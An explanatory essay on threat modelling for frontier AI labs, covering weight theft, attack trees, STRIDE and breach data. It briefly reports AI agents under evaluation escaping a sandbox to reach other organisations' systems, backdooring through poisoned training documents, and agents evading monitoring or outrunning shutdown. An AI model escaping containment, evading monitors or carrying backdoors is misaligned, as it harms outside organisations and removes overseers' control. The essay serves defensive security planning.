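# Threat modelling for AI labs: operational security failures and advanced attacks

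## What an AI lab has to protect, and how its security fails

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds AI models at least as capable as any others at the time. Training such a model takes a great deal of money, specialised chips, very large datasets and a lot of unpublished know-how, and it produces a set of files. Competitors, criminals and foreign governments all have reasons to want those files or the knowledge behind them, and some attackers would rather sabotage the model than copy it. A lab's security team cannot address every danger at once, so it has to decide which to address first.

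Information security has three standard goals. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read or copy something. Integrity means data and systems stay free of unauthorised change. Availability means systems work when people need them. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply these goals to AI: a stolen model is a loss of confidentiality, a hidden backdoor in a model is a loss of integrity, and a data centre knocked offline by a flood of traffic is a loss of availability. They think market incentives protect availability well enough, since outages cost revenue straight away, and that integrity gets far too little attention.

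### The assets

Official guidance on AI security calls for an early inventory of assets. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, includes "Identify, track and protect the assets" among the principles in its baseline standard. According to Professional Security's summary, the 2023 British and American guidelines list models, data, prompts, software, documentation and logs. For a frontier lab, it helps to group these assets by the kind of target each one is.

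Model weights are the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's limits. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained the incentive to steal weights by comparing costs. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Those models are old now, but a thief still avoids nearly all of the expense.

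The large size of model weights favours the defender. A frontier model takes up terabytes and is stored in relatively few places, and most staff and software need the model's answers rather than the file itself. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes. Over a connection that carries a gigabyte per second, a thief needs about half an hour to copy it out. A lab can't disconnect the machines, because paying customers need the model online, but it can cap outgoing traffic. At a megabyte per second, the same copy takes 23 days, which gives the lab much longer to notice the theft. Anthropic introduced a preliminary version of such a cap in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4.

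Algorithmic insights are the unpublished techniques and know-how for building better or cheaper models, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data, a method of tuning a model after its main training, or a trick for running it at lower cost. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give the thief one model that is usable at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model built afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it or can sell it to someone who does.

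Insights are nearly the opposite of weights as targets. They appear in code, design documents, chat channels and people's heads, and many employees need them to do their jobs. Some fit into a few sentences. Sending a page of pseudocode would take a few thousandths of a second under the one-megabyte cap, and someone could also memorise it and leave the building without touching the network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, and experts they consulted said that an important idea could escape through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

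OpenAI's arrangements show the contrast inside one company. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters story from late 2026, cites five people familiar with the company. They said that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. They also said that much of the research documentation was once kept on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI replied, without necessarily contradicting them, that the repository does not contain the weights, that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that it has restricted access further.

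Customer data covers what users type, the files they upload, the answers they get and their account records. A breach first harms people outside the company, who had no say in its security. A table of names and email addresses is small, so its size does not make it harder to steal. The lab cannot isolate customer data in one place because its products need it constantly. Suppliers often handle some of it too.

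Credentials are passwords, access keys and the tokens that keep a user logged in. Their value lies almost entirely in what they unlock. A lab that discovers a theft can cancel and reissue them, which it can't do with weights. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes how outside researchers got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, then used one employee's set-up for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reach the company's internal code repository on GitHub. They stopped there, but in theory they could also have reached Slack and email, because people can connect those services to the same account.

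A lab also has to protect the integrity of its training and evaluation, which an attacker can damage without taking anything. A cap on outgoing traffic does not prevent this. Banerjee and Aarne separate sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. One form of subversion is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until it meets a trigger phrase and then makes it, for example, write insecure code. They cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attacker may not have to break in, because labs gather training text from public sources where anybody can plant it. Evaluations need the same protection, because a lab that trusts falsified test results may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

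The last asset is the sandbox, a test environment in which a lab tries out capable AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools). A lab has to keep intruders out of a sandbox, as with its other assets, but it also has to keep the agent in. OpenAI reported that models under cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, running with reduced safeguards, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the episode had made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, which employees often modified for their own work; the company says it does now.

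### The defender's lapse and the attacker's capacity

An operational failure is a loss or exposure that takes no unusual skill to exploit, because the organisation's own access rules, settings, staff or suppliers allowed it. An advanced attack is a targeted operation that uses capabilities few actors have and could succeed even against a well-run organisation. Such attacks typically use a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor and the wider security community have neither discovered nor mitigated. An insider is anyone with authorised access who causes harm with it, whether maliciously, under pressure or by mistake.

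How far the defender left the way open is a separate question from how much capacity (skill, money, people, time) the attack needs. Putting the first two at opposite ends of one scale, with sloppy companies and amateur thieves at one end and careful companies and spies at the other, mixes up these questions. Four invented cases can be told apart once the questions are asked separately.

| Invented case | Defender's lapse | Capacity the attack needs |
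|---|---|---|
| A contractor leaves training code in a public storage folder, and a stranger downloads it | Large | Almost none |
| A state's intelligence service logs in with an engineer's stolen password, and the system makes no second check | Large | Little to get in |
| A rival recruits an engineer, who copies out a training recipe that her job requires her to read | Small or none | Moderate: money, patience and a feel for people, but hardly any hacking |
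| An attacker uses a zero-day against a server that its owners update, watch and restrict | Small or none | High |

When an intelligence service gets in with a stolen password, the entry is an operational failure, because a teenager with the same password would have got in too. This is true even though the service may be as capable as any attacker and may do things once inside that few others could. Knowing that a state was behind a theft therefore does not show whether it was an operational failure or an advanced attack.

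Expert ratings support the same conclusion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 specialists how feasible each route to an insight was for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, which run from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The specialists judged several routes feasible for every class, including exposed credentials, wrong settings, former employees and tricking staff. The researchers attribute this mainly to human and process failures on the defender's side. Other routes require a more capable attacker. In RAND's earlier study of weights, eight of the 38 routes looked infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for at least one of the top two. Both studies report judgements rather than counts of attacks, and the experts in the earlier one agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones. But even if the findings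 are only roughly right, the single line is wrong, because careless defenders lose things to every class of attacker, including states, while some attacks are feasible only for states.

The axes describe a single step better than a whole operation, because real attackers usually chain several steps. In the 2026 OpenAI episode, for instance, the agents combined previously unknown flaws with credentials that had leaked online, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*.

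Insiders can fall anywhere on either axis. An engineer who pastes an access key into the wrong chat channel causes a plain operational failure, while an engineer whom a foreign service has cultivated for two years is part of something much closer to an advanced attack. Both already have access that an outsider would have to work for. RAND puts insiders in its third class of attacker, next to large criminal groups. A lone employee has far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, but access makes up for the difference. RAND estimates that defending robustly against insiders takes an investment comparable to defending against large criminal groups, though the measures only partly overlap.

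The lapse is just as hard to pin down. The recruited engineer in the table needed to read the recipe, so the company did nothing wrong by showing it to her. But if she could also read the recipes of forty other teams, and took those too, most of what the company lost was material it had no reason to let her see.

### The basic controls

A handful of ordinary defences come up in nearly every argument about lab security.

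- Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical key or a code from a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in.
- Least privilege means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs.
- Network segmentation divides a company's network into zones with checks between them, so that an intruder in one zone cannot move freely into the next.
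- Patching means installing repairs for known software flaws before attackers get round to using them.
- Logging means recording who did what on which system, so that staff can spot an intrusion or reconstruct it afterwards.
- Limits on outgoing data restrict how much can leave a protected zone, how fast and to where.

None of these measures protects every asset. Patching cannot remove a zero-day, because no patch exists yet, and limits on outgoing data protect weights far better than ideas. Security staff therefore combine them, which they call defence in depth. OpenAI urges organisations to build defence in depth and least privilege into their systems, and to add substitute protections, called compensating controls, where patching would disrupt an essential service. Anthropic's 2025 programme had more than 100 controls. Many were standard practice at other security-conscious organisations,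 including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights.

### The question in dispute

A lab cannot do all of this at once and prepare for spies as well, because security takes money, people and, perhaps hardest to replace, the patience of researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two lowest of their five levels of protection to impose little burden. They expect noticeable constraints at the third level, and think the top two would probably reshape how a company works, with isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel and conversation. Such restrictions would be hard to introduce in a field that grew out of universities, where people discuss their work openly. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher whom Reuters quoted, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. OpenAI disputes this and says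 it invests heavily in defence against insiders, criminals and states.

Security also takes staff away from other work. One person told Reuters that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal "code red" that mobilised more than 250 people and took precedence over everything except critical business operations. No company can work like that all year, yet Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September 2026 that top AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

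In *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says the company is investing in both "doing the basics correctly" and defences that use its most advanced models. Doing both is sensible, but it doesn't settle which should come first when money, staff and patience for friction are limited. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately do not rank the measures within each of their levels, and leave that choice to the companies. Some would first close the ordinary gaps that any attacker can use. Others would start now on defences against states, because some of those take years to build. Still others would begin with the risk from people who already have access.

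## How a threat model is built

A threat model is a structured account of what an organisation wants to protect, from whom, by which routes it could lose those things, and what it will do about each route. Anyone who argues that a lab should start with exposed credentials, foreign spies or its own staff is relying on a threat model, even if it is unwritten. Engineers developed most threat modelling methods for ordinary software, long before frontier labs existed. The methods carry over fairly well, but each makes some dangers easier to notice than others, so the choice of method influences which dangers a lab prioritises.

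### Four questions and a diagram

Many teams begin with four questions that Shostack, a former Microsoft engineer, refined over several years. He explains the wording of each in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). The first is "What are we working on?" rather than "What are we building?", because asking about "building" tempts people to analyse everything that already exists, including parts nobody plans to change. At a lab, the answer might be the servers for next month's model rather than the whole company network. The second question, "What can go wrong?", leaves out the word "threat" so that people can answer without first agreeing on what a threat is.

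Next the team decides what to do about each problem. Shostack avoids the word "fix" because a team can also remove a risk by dropping a feature, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. Last, the team asks whether it did a good job, which covers both whether the exercise worked and whether it was worth the time. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a group of practitioners sets a lower standard, a "good enough job". Shostack sees the appeal of this standard for beginners but thinks it draws attention away from whether the work improves over time.

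None of the four questions mentions an attacker. That is reasonable for a company that sells packaged software. As Shostack explained in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, such a company can hardly estimate who will attack, because its customers face different threats. A lab, however, runs its own systems and has a fair idea of who wants its weights. It has to add the question "from whom?" because the dispute over priorities is largely about attackers.

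Dividing the work by team can also miss attacks that cross team boundaries. Shostack wants each team to model the part it is working on, because it can change that part. But the outside researchers who went from ChatGPT accounts through Codex to OpenAI's code repository crossed several products, which different teams probably look after. Each team could have had a decent threat model without any of those models including that route.

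Engineers usually answer the opening question by drawing a data-flow diagram, which shows outside entities (such as users), processes (running code), data stores, and the data flows between them. Microsoft added trust boundaries, dotted lines that separate parts of the system with different privileges. Shostack reports that a typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements. A crude one for a lab would run from public web pages through a program that collects and cleans text, into the training cluster, then to the store that holds the weights, and then to the servers that answer customers. Engineers, suppliers and coding agents would also connect to the system, and most of the threats worth examining would be where those connections cross a trust boundary.

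No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a book chapter on securing AI systems, contains two worked diagrams. In one, the user's browser is a low-trust zone, the interface that receives requests is medium-trust, and the model and databases behind it are high-trust. The other also covers development, with a boundary between experimentation (low trust) and production (higher trust). A frontier lab could easily misread "low trust" as "low value", but the label means that production should not accept code or data from the experimental side without checks. A frontier lab creates its weights on the experimental side. According to the chapter, research environments are also often less hardened, so a lab's most valuable files may be created in one of its less protected zones.

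A diagram like this is good for finding forgotten connections, such as a notebook with an access key typed into it or an outside library that both the training code and the production servers load. It is poor at representing people. Shostack calls modelling users "tremendously challenging" and says that failing to do it well leads to problems such as phishing. Conversations are even harder to represent, so these diagrams leave out leaks such as an employee sharing an algorithmic insight at a party. The diagram can also go out of date. If employees modify a test sandbox for their own work, as people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees often did, the diagram may show a boundary that no longer exists.

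### STRIDE

Once engineers have a diagram, they need a systematic way to search it for threats. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) gave Microsoft's product teams a checklist of six threat types, whose initials spell STRIDE. It defines a threat as any potential occurrence with an undesirable effect, "malicious or otherwise", so accidents count. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* pairs the six types with the security properties that guard against them. The lab examples here are invented.

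| Threat type | Property at stake | Example at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | Authentication | An outsider logs in to the training cluster with an engineer's password |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes a model's safety-test results before the release decision |
| Repudiation (being able to deny an act) | Non-repudiation | An engineer copies the weights, and the store keeps no record of who read them |
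| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A wrong setting lets one customer read another's conversations |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests takes the model offline |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An agent under test gains administrator rights on the machine that runs its sandbox |

Microsoft later turned the checklist into a routine called STRIDE per element. For each item in the diagram, engineers consider only the threats that tend to affect items of that kind. For the file store that holds the weights, they would ask how somebody could alter the file, copy it or make it unavailable. For a log store, they would add repudiation, because an intruder may delete the record of the intrusion. Shostack presents this as a method for engineers who know a little about security. The list reflects the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates, and Shostack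 does not claim that it is universal.

The STRIDE categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* gives the example of an attacker who gains higher privileges and then tampers with data, which fits two categories. The overlap hardly matters if the aim is to find problems rather than classify them.

A lab should worry more about the threats that Kohnfelder and Garg put outside STRIDE's six categories. They warn that there is "very little we can do" about an administrator who turns rogue, and that most software assumes physical security. An engineer who sells a training recipe that her job requires her to read has not spoofed anybody or raised her privileges. The disclosure happens when she passes the recipe on, perhaps in conversation, and software diagrams don't include that step. STRIDE also doesn't record the attacker's capacity. A login with a stolen password gets the same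 entry whoever the attacker is. That suits someone who wants to close every gap, but it is little help to someone who has to choose which ones to close.

### Catalogues of observed attacks

STRIDE is a list of things that could happen. Security teams use ATT&CK to look up what attackers have done. It is a public catalogue that the American non-profit research organisation MITRE (2026) describes as "grounded in real-world observations". In ATT&CK, a tactic is what an intruder wants at some stage of an operation, such as getting in or carrying data out, and a technique is a way of doing it. The part of the October 2026 release that covers company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 178 attacking groups and 57 campaigns, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). New entries in that release include AI-related techniques and a campaign against Mexican government infrastructure in which the attackers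 used AI to help them.

A lab can identify the groups that steal technology, look up the techniques they use, and check whether it could block or at least detect each one. This gives higher priority to dull attacks that dozens of groups have used than to exotic ones that no group has ever used.

But ATT&CK can only include operations that somebody detected and reported, and the most capable states are presumably the best at avoiding detection. A lab that plans only from ATT&CK will therefore lean towards defending against ordinary techniques, partly because they really are common and partly because they are easier to detect. The number of groups that use a technique is also a poor guide to how often they use it or how often it works.

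ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, is MITRE's framework for attacks on AI. It keeps most of the stages of an ordinary intrusion and adds others, such as gaining access to the model and staging an attack on it. The No Starch Press chapter regroups these by the part of the system they affect: data, models, supply chain, infrastructure, outputs, and the people in charge. Applying these categories to the chapter's diagrams reveals poisoned training data arriving through the collection service, a trained model file that somebody alters before it reaches production, and access keys left in notebooks, which is an ordinary security failure. The chapter recommends ATLAS for systems that are not agents, a limit that matters to labs whose agents write code and operate infrastructure.

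### An attack tree for stolen weights

An attack tree shows how separate weaknesses combine, which a checklist or catalogue does not. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. The attacker needs only one of the branches under an OR node, but all of the branches under an AND node. Schneier (1999) uses a safe as his example in *Attack Trees*. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange in advance for the safe to be installed incorrectly. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node, because the thief has to both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud.

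Each branch can carry a value, such as its cost or chance of success, and the analyst combines these values from the bottom of the tree to the top. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. Schneier drew a tree for PGP, an email encryption program. PGP users argued about the length of their encryption keys, but the tree showed that key length hardly mattered, because recording the victim's keystrokes was much easier than breaking the encryption.

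Here is a small tree for a lab, with every number invented. The goal is a usable copy of the weights, and there are three routes:

- **Password route:** the attacker steals an engineer's credential AND storage permissions are so broad that this credential opens the weight store.
- **Bribery route:** the attacker bribes an engineer who has access.
- **Zero-day route:** the attacker has a working zero-day AND gets the copy out unnoticed.

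Suppose the steps are independent, so that success at one tells us nothing about the others. At an AND node the probabilities multiply. At the top, the analyst works out the chance that every route fails and subtracts it from one. For a criminal group, the password route succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, bribery with 0.03 and the zero-day route with 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The chance that at least one succeeds is

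1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.03) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.163, or 16.3%.

A state gets the same sum with different inputs. Only the permission factor, 0.4, stays put, because it describes the lab's own housekeeping.

| | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|
| Password route | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| Bribery route | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Zero-day route | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| **Weights lost** | **16.3%** | **72.3%** |
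| After cutting the permission factor from 0.4 to 0.05 | 6.4% | 64.7% |
| After halving the zero-day factor instead | 15.5% | 59.6% |

Against the criminal group, tidying up permissions removes more than half the risk, while work on zero-days barely reduces it. Against the state, work on zero-days helps more than tidying up permissions, though neither comes close to making the lab safe. Two security chiefs could therefore agree on every fact about the company and still choose different first projects because they have different attackers in mind. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage on attack trees in a book about securing servers, advises modelling as many types of attacker as seem realistic, and redoing a tree this size for each one takes minutes.

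The table leaves out the cost of each fix, which an expected-loss calculation should include. The two fixes also differ in size, since one cuts a factor to an eighth and the other halves another. Limiting permissions mostly takes persistence and a willingness to annoy colleagues. How a lab would halve a state's chance of finding a zero-day is much less obvious, but halving the chance of an unnoticed exit gives the same 59.6%, because the two factors on that route multiply.

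### How far to trust the tree

The weakest assumption is that credential theft and broad permissions are independent. An attacker who can choose whose password to steal will look for someone with wide access, and a company careless enough to leave keys exposed is probably careless about permissions too. For the criminal group, the estimates were 0.3 for stealing a credential and 0.4 for broad permissions, which gives the password route a 0.12 chance of success if the two are independent. With the same estimates, that chance could be as high as 0.3 if every stolen credential has broad permissions, or zero if none does. With the other two routes unchanged, the total could be anywhere from 4.9% to 33.5%, and the tree doesn't show where in that range the lab is.

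The tree is also missing a node. It includes an unnoticed exit only on the zero-day route, but a thief with a stolen password also has to get terabytes out of the building. If both network routes depend on the same unnoticed exit, and the state's chance of managing it is still 0.6, the state's total drops to 65.6%. Halving the exit factor then lowers the total to 47.8%, compared with 52.8% for halving the zero-day factor and 63.9% for fixing permissions, so adding the missing node changes the best first fix. In *Attack Trees*, Shostack (2014) treats completeness as a basic weakness of the method, because nobody knows how many branches a tree ought to have. For example, a designer listing ways to open a safe without the combination may never think of liquid nitrogen and a hammer.

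Shostack also found that published trees don't mark AND and OR consistently. Someone who misreads the password route as an OR would estimate the criminal group's chance of success on it at 58% instead of 12%. Many of the branches a thorough analyst finds also end in something the team can't fix, such as a flaw in a supplier's hardware.

Attackers also adapt to defences. In Schneier's safe example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay until a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because the thieves switch to threats. The same thing happens in the lab's tree if each attacker picks the most promising route instead of trying all three. The criminal group begins with the password route at 12%. Once the lab fixes permissions, that route falls to 1.5%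 and the group turns to bribery, at 3%. A state begins with the zero-day route at 48%, so fixing permissions makes no difference to it. Halving the zero-day factor lowers that route to 24%, and the state bribes an engineer instead, at 30%. Someone who wants to put insiders first could fairly point out that bribery is the best route left to both attackers once the lab has made the changes the other two camps want.

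The probabilities are guesses, because no lab has a record of hundreds of attempted weight thefts to count from. Even RAND's scoring of attack routes rests on expert judgement. An analyst can, however, vary the guesses and see which conclusions still hold. If the criminal group's chance of stealing a credential is 0.1 instead of 0.3, fixing permissions still beats halving the zero-day factor, leaving a risk of 5.4% rather than 7.8%. The conclusion about the state reverses if its chance of having a working zero-day is 0.4 rather than 0.8. Fixing permissions then leaves the lower risk, 48.4% against 53.2%. In this example, the advice for dealing with criminals is therefore fairly robust, but the advice for dealing with states depends on a number nobody outside an intelligence agency could check.

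Many organisations score risks in words rather than decimals. NIST, the American standards agency, sets out a procedure in SP 800-30, its guide to risk assessment. For a deliberate attack, assessors rate the attacker's capability, intent and interest in the target. They then rate how likely the attacker is to try, how likely an attempt is to do harm, and how bad the harm would be. They use a grid to turn these ratings into a risk level, from very low to very high. The guide also covers accidents and equipment failures, so ordinary failures and advanced attacks can go into one table.

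They may well be rated equal, though. On the guide's sample grid, a high likelihood of moderate harm and a low likelihood of very high harm both count as moderate risk. A lab could give the same grade to a contractor's exposed storage folder and a state's theft of the lab's weights, and still not know which to treat first. Verbal ratings need definitions as much as numerical ones do. Shostack criticised DREAD, a scoring scheme that Microsoft added to its threat modelling, for using numbers without defining their scales, which made a judgement look like a calculation. "Low likelihood" has the same problem if one assessor means once a decade and another means once a century.

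### Hazards without an attacker

Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long dealt with accidents in which every part worked but the system failed. In slides published by USENIX, a computing association, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that the usual practice of analysing a system part by part assumes that each part behaves the same alone as in the whole, and that feedback loops don't matter. She thinks neither is true of tightly coupled software. Her alternative, systems-theoretic analysis, begins with the losses an organisation can't accept. The analyst then models the organisation as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and looks for ways a command could be missing, wrong or late.

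In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three methods of this family to a generic frontier lab that uses an AI coding agent internally. They were mainly concerned with staff losing the ability to constrain or halt the agent, but they also listed the theft of proprietary information as a loss. With the best known of the three methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, they modelled an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent, all acting on the company's code. One hazard they found is that an order to shut the agent down could arrive after the damage is done. This can happen even if nobody makes a mistake, because the oversight team may recognise the problem at once but be delayed by its own approval procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue.

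The same reasoning applies to theft of model weights. Suppose an alarm on outgoing data goes off on time, but the engineer on duty can't cut the connection without permission from a director, who is asleep. Without a cap on outgoing traffic, the weights could be gone in about half an hour. An attack tree would probably list the alarm as a defence on that branch and give the theft a low probability, without accounting for the delay.

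Carlucci and colleagues reviewed published safety frameworks and regulations and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, they found a named holder of the authority to expand a deployment, but none for the authority to pause or restrict it. The review covered only public documents, so a lab may have settled this privately.

The third method, Functional Resonance Analysis, examines ordinary variation in how people work, and it suggests why safeguards may not fail independently. For example, over some months, exceptions to access rules accumulate, staff switch off monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the number of code changes grows while the number of reviewers doesn't. Each decision is sensible, but they all respond to the same pressures, so the safeguards weaken together. A lab that multiplies the small failure probabilities of four layers of defence will then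 greatly underestimate the chance that all four fail. A model upgrade can have a similar effect overnight, because the monitoring was calibrated to the old model's behaviour.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that any of this happens at a real lab. They used language models to suggest candidate scenarios, and they accept that other analysts would plausibly have drawn the system differently. They also decline to rank the hazards or assign them probabilities. Doing so would take incident histories and workload data that only the companies have, and without that data the numbers would look better founded than they were. That seems right, but it means a security chief gets a fuller list of hazards without guidance on which to tackle first.

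Another limit of Functional Resonance Analysis is that it assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, which is not true of spies or bribed engineers. Carlucci and colleagues note that an agent which adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would also break this assumption. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research where work on AI security was most needed. Threat modelling for "AI self-attacks", in which a model attacks the infrastructure that hosts it, ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and, as they disclose, could profit from several of the recommendations. Even so, after OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in 2026,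 it would be odd for a lab to list its agents as things to protect but not as possible attackers.

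## The case for fixing ordinary failures first

In *This World of Ours* (2014), James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, made a comic version of the case for starting with ordinary failures. He complained that the threat models in security papers read like soap operas, full of villains with fantastic yet oddly limited powers. Real threat models, he wrote, are simpler: "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad". In his view, a good password and the sense not to answer junk email will probably be enough against anyone except Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, against which nothing will work. His table of remedies recommends strong passwords against a vengeful ex-partner, strong passwords and common sense against organised criminals, and magical amulets or faking your own death against Mossad.

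Mickens thought researchers were busy with attacks that threaten almost nobody, such as hijacking a pacemaker by radio, while most people still had no easy way to make passwords that were both strong and memorable. "Security people need to get their priorities straight", he wrote. If no defence works against Mossad, effort is better spent on ordinary problems.

That conclusion doesn't carry over well to a lab. Mickens was writing about one person's email, and a lab that holds model weights can't accept the risk of a state attack the way that person can. Even if a lab can't fully protect itself against a state, it gains something by making a theft slower, more expensive or easier to notice, because even the best intelligence service has a limited number of skilled operators and would rather not get caught. The table also has no category between criminals and Mossad.

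The joke has another gap. Mickens's Mossad swaps the victim's phone for a piece of uranium, but a real intelligence service may simply log in with a stolen password, and basic controls are some use against that. The case for fixing ordinary failures first therefore does not depend on states being unstoppable. It rests on the claims that most breaches begin with stolen credentials, unpatched software, wrong settings or suppliers, and that attackers of every kind take the easiest route that works. One basic control hinders many attackers at once, and an exotic defence achieves little if they can still get in by ordinary means.

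### How breaches begin

Most of the numbers in this debate come from two annual reports. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Nearly a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers, supplied the data. Verizon counts a breach only if an unauthorised party definitely obtained data, so it leaves out a folder that was exposed but never opened. Mandiant, the part of Google that companies call in after an intrusion, based *M-Trends 2026* (2026) on more than 500,000 hours spent investigating targeted attacks during 2025.

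| | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw as the way in | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials as the way in | 13% | 9% |
| Stolen credentials at any stage | 39% | not given |
| Phishing (deceptive messages) as the way in | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Live deception, such as a call from a fake help desk, as the way in | 6% | 11% (voice only) |
| Third party involved | 48% | 5% (as the way in) |
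| Unintentional human contribution | 62% | not given |

Verizon and Mandiant report very different figures for third-party breaches because they count different things. Verizon includes any breach made possible by a flaw in a supplier's product, which covers most exploited software. Mandiant counts only cases where the attacker broke into one organisation and used that access to reach another. Verizon's 48% therefore does not measure how much the suppliers' own security matters to a lab.

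The 62% includes people who fell for a trick as well as people who made a mistake. Breaches that consist mainly of a mistake, such as sending data to the wrong person or putting a database online without access controls, make up only about 8% of Verizon's total. Wrong settings therefore start a fairly small share of the breaches in this sample, although they often make breaches worse later.

Whether "most" breaches start with an ordinary failure depends on the exploited flaws. In Verizon's figures, stolen credentials, phishing and live deception add up to 35%. Exploited flaws bring the total to 66%, but an exploited flaw is an ordinary failure only if the victim could have patched it. On these four routes alone, the claim needs about half of the exploited flaws to have had a patch available. (The figures exclude breaches that began with an employee's error or misuse, and counting the errors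 would help the claim a little.)

Verizon has some evidence that old flaws matter. It looked at 991 flaws that attackers were known to have used and that showed activity over the past year. Attackers tried to exploit nearly half of them almost every day, and four fifths of that group dated from before 2024. But these figures count attempts, and many attempts fail.

Mandiant's evidence weakens the case for fixing ordinary failures first. The three flaws its investigators encountered most often, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days when attackers began using them. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before a patch came out in April 2025, and six more exploited it afterwards. Prompt patching could have stopped only the later six. Mandiant nonetheless writes that "the vast majority of successful intrusions still stem from human and systemic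 failures". That may be true, but "systemic failures" is so broad that it could cover nearly anything.

Verizon and Mandiant both sell security services, and neither sample is made up of AI labs. High-tech companies were Mandiant's most frequent clients, at 17% of investigations, but that category is broad. If either sample resembles a frontier lab's situation, it is probably Mandiant's, because it consists of targeted attacks. Stolen credentials were the way in for fewer of the intrusions in Mandiant's sample than in Verizon's.

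### Cheap routes and shared defences

Some criminals, known as brokers, break into companies and sell the access to others, such as ransomware gangs. Their prices give some idea of what an ordinary route costs. According to Verizon, a typical broker asks about $700 for access through an ordinary account and about $1,300 for an administrator's. A buyer who can get in at these prices has little reason to develop a zero-day, though access to a frontier lab would presumably cost far more.

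Verizon also reports that, among ransomware victims with a known credential leak during the year, half had one in the 95 days before the attack became public. This is weaker evidence than the prices, because larger organisations had a median of around 20 leaks a year. At that rate, most of them would have a leak in any 95-day period, whether or not they were attacked.

This market also means that a gap found by a petty criminal may be passed on to a more capable attacker. In 10% of the cases where Mandiant could identify how the intruder got in, the intruder used access that a different group had established. The handover sometimes took less than 30 seconds. A security team that ranks alerts by how dangerous the first intruder looks could therefore dismiss the start of a much more serious attack. For people who put ordinary failures first, this is a good reason not to sort gaps too strictly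 by attacker.

Basic controls are useful because the lab doesn't have to predict who will attack it. Verizon calls credential abuse a "chokepoint", since attackers who got in some other way often need a password later to reach what they want. This is why credential abuse features in 39% of breaches but is the way in for only 13%. A second login check can therefore interrupt an attack that began with a software flaw. Similarly, a company that promptly installed SAP's patch kept out all six of the later groups, whether they wanted money or secrets.

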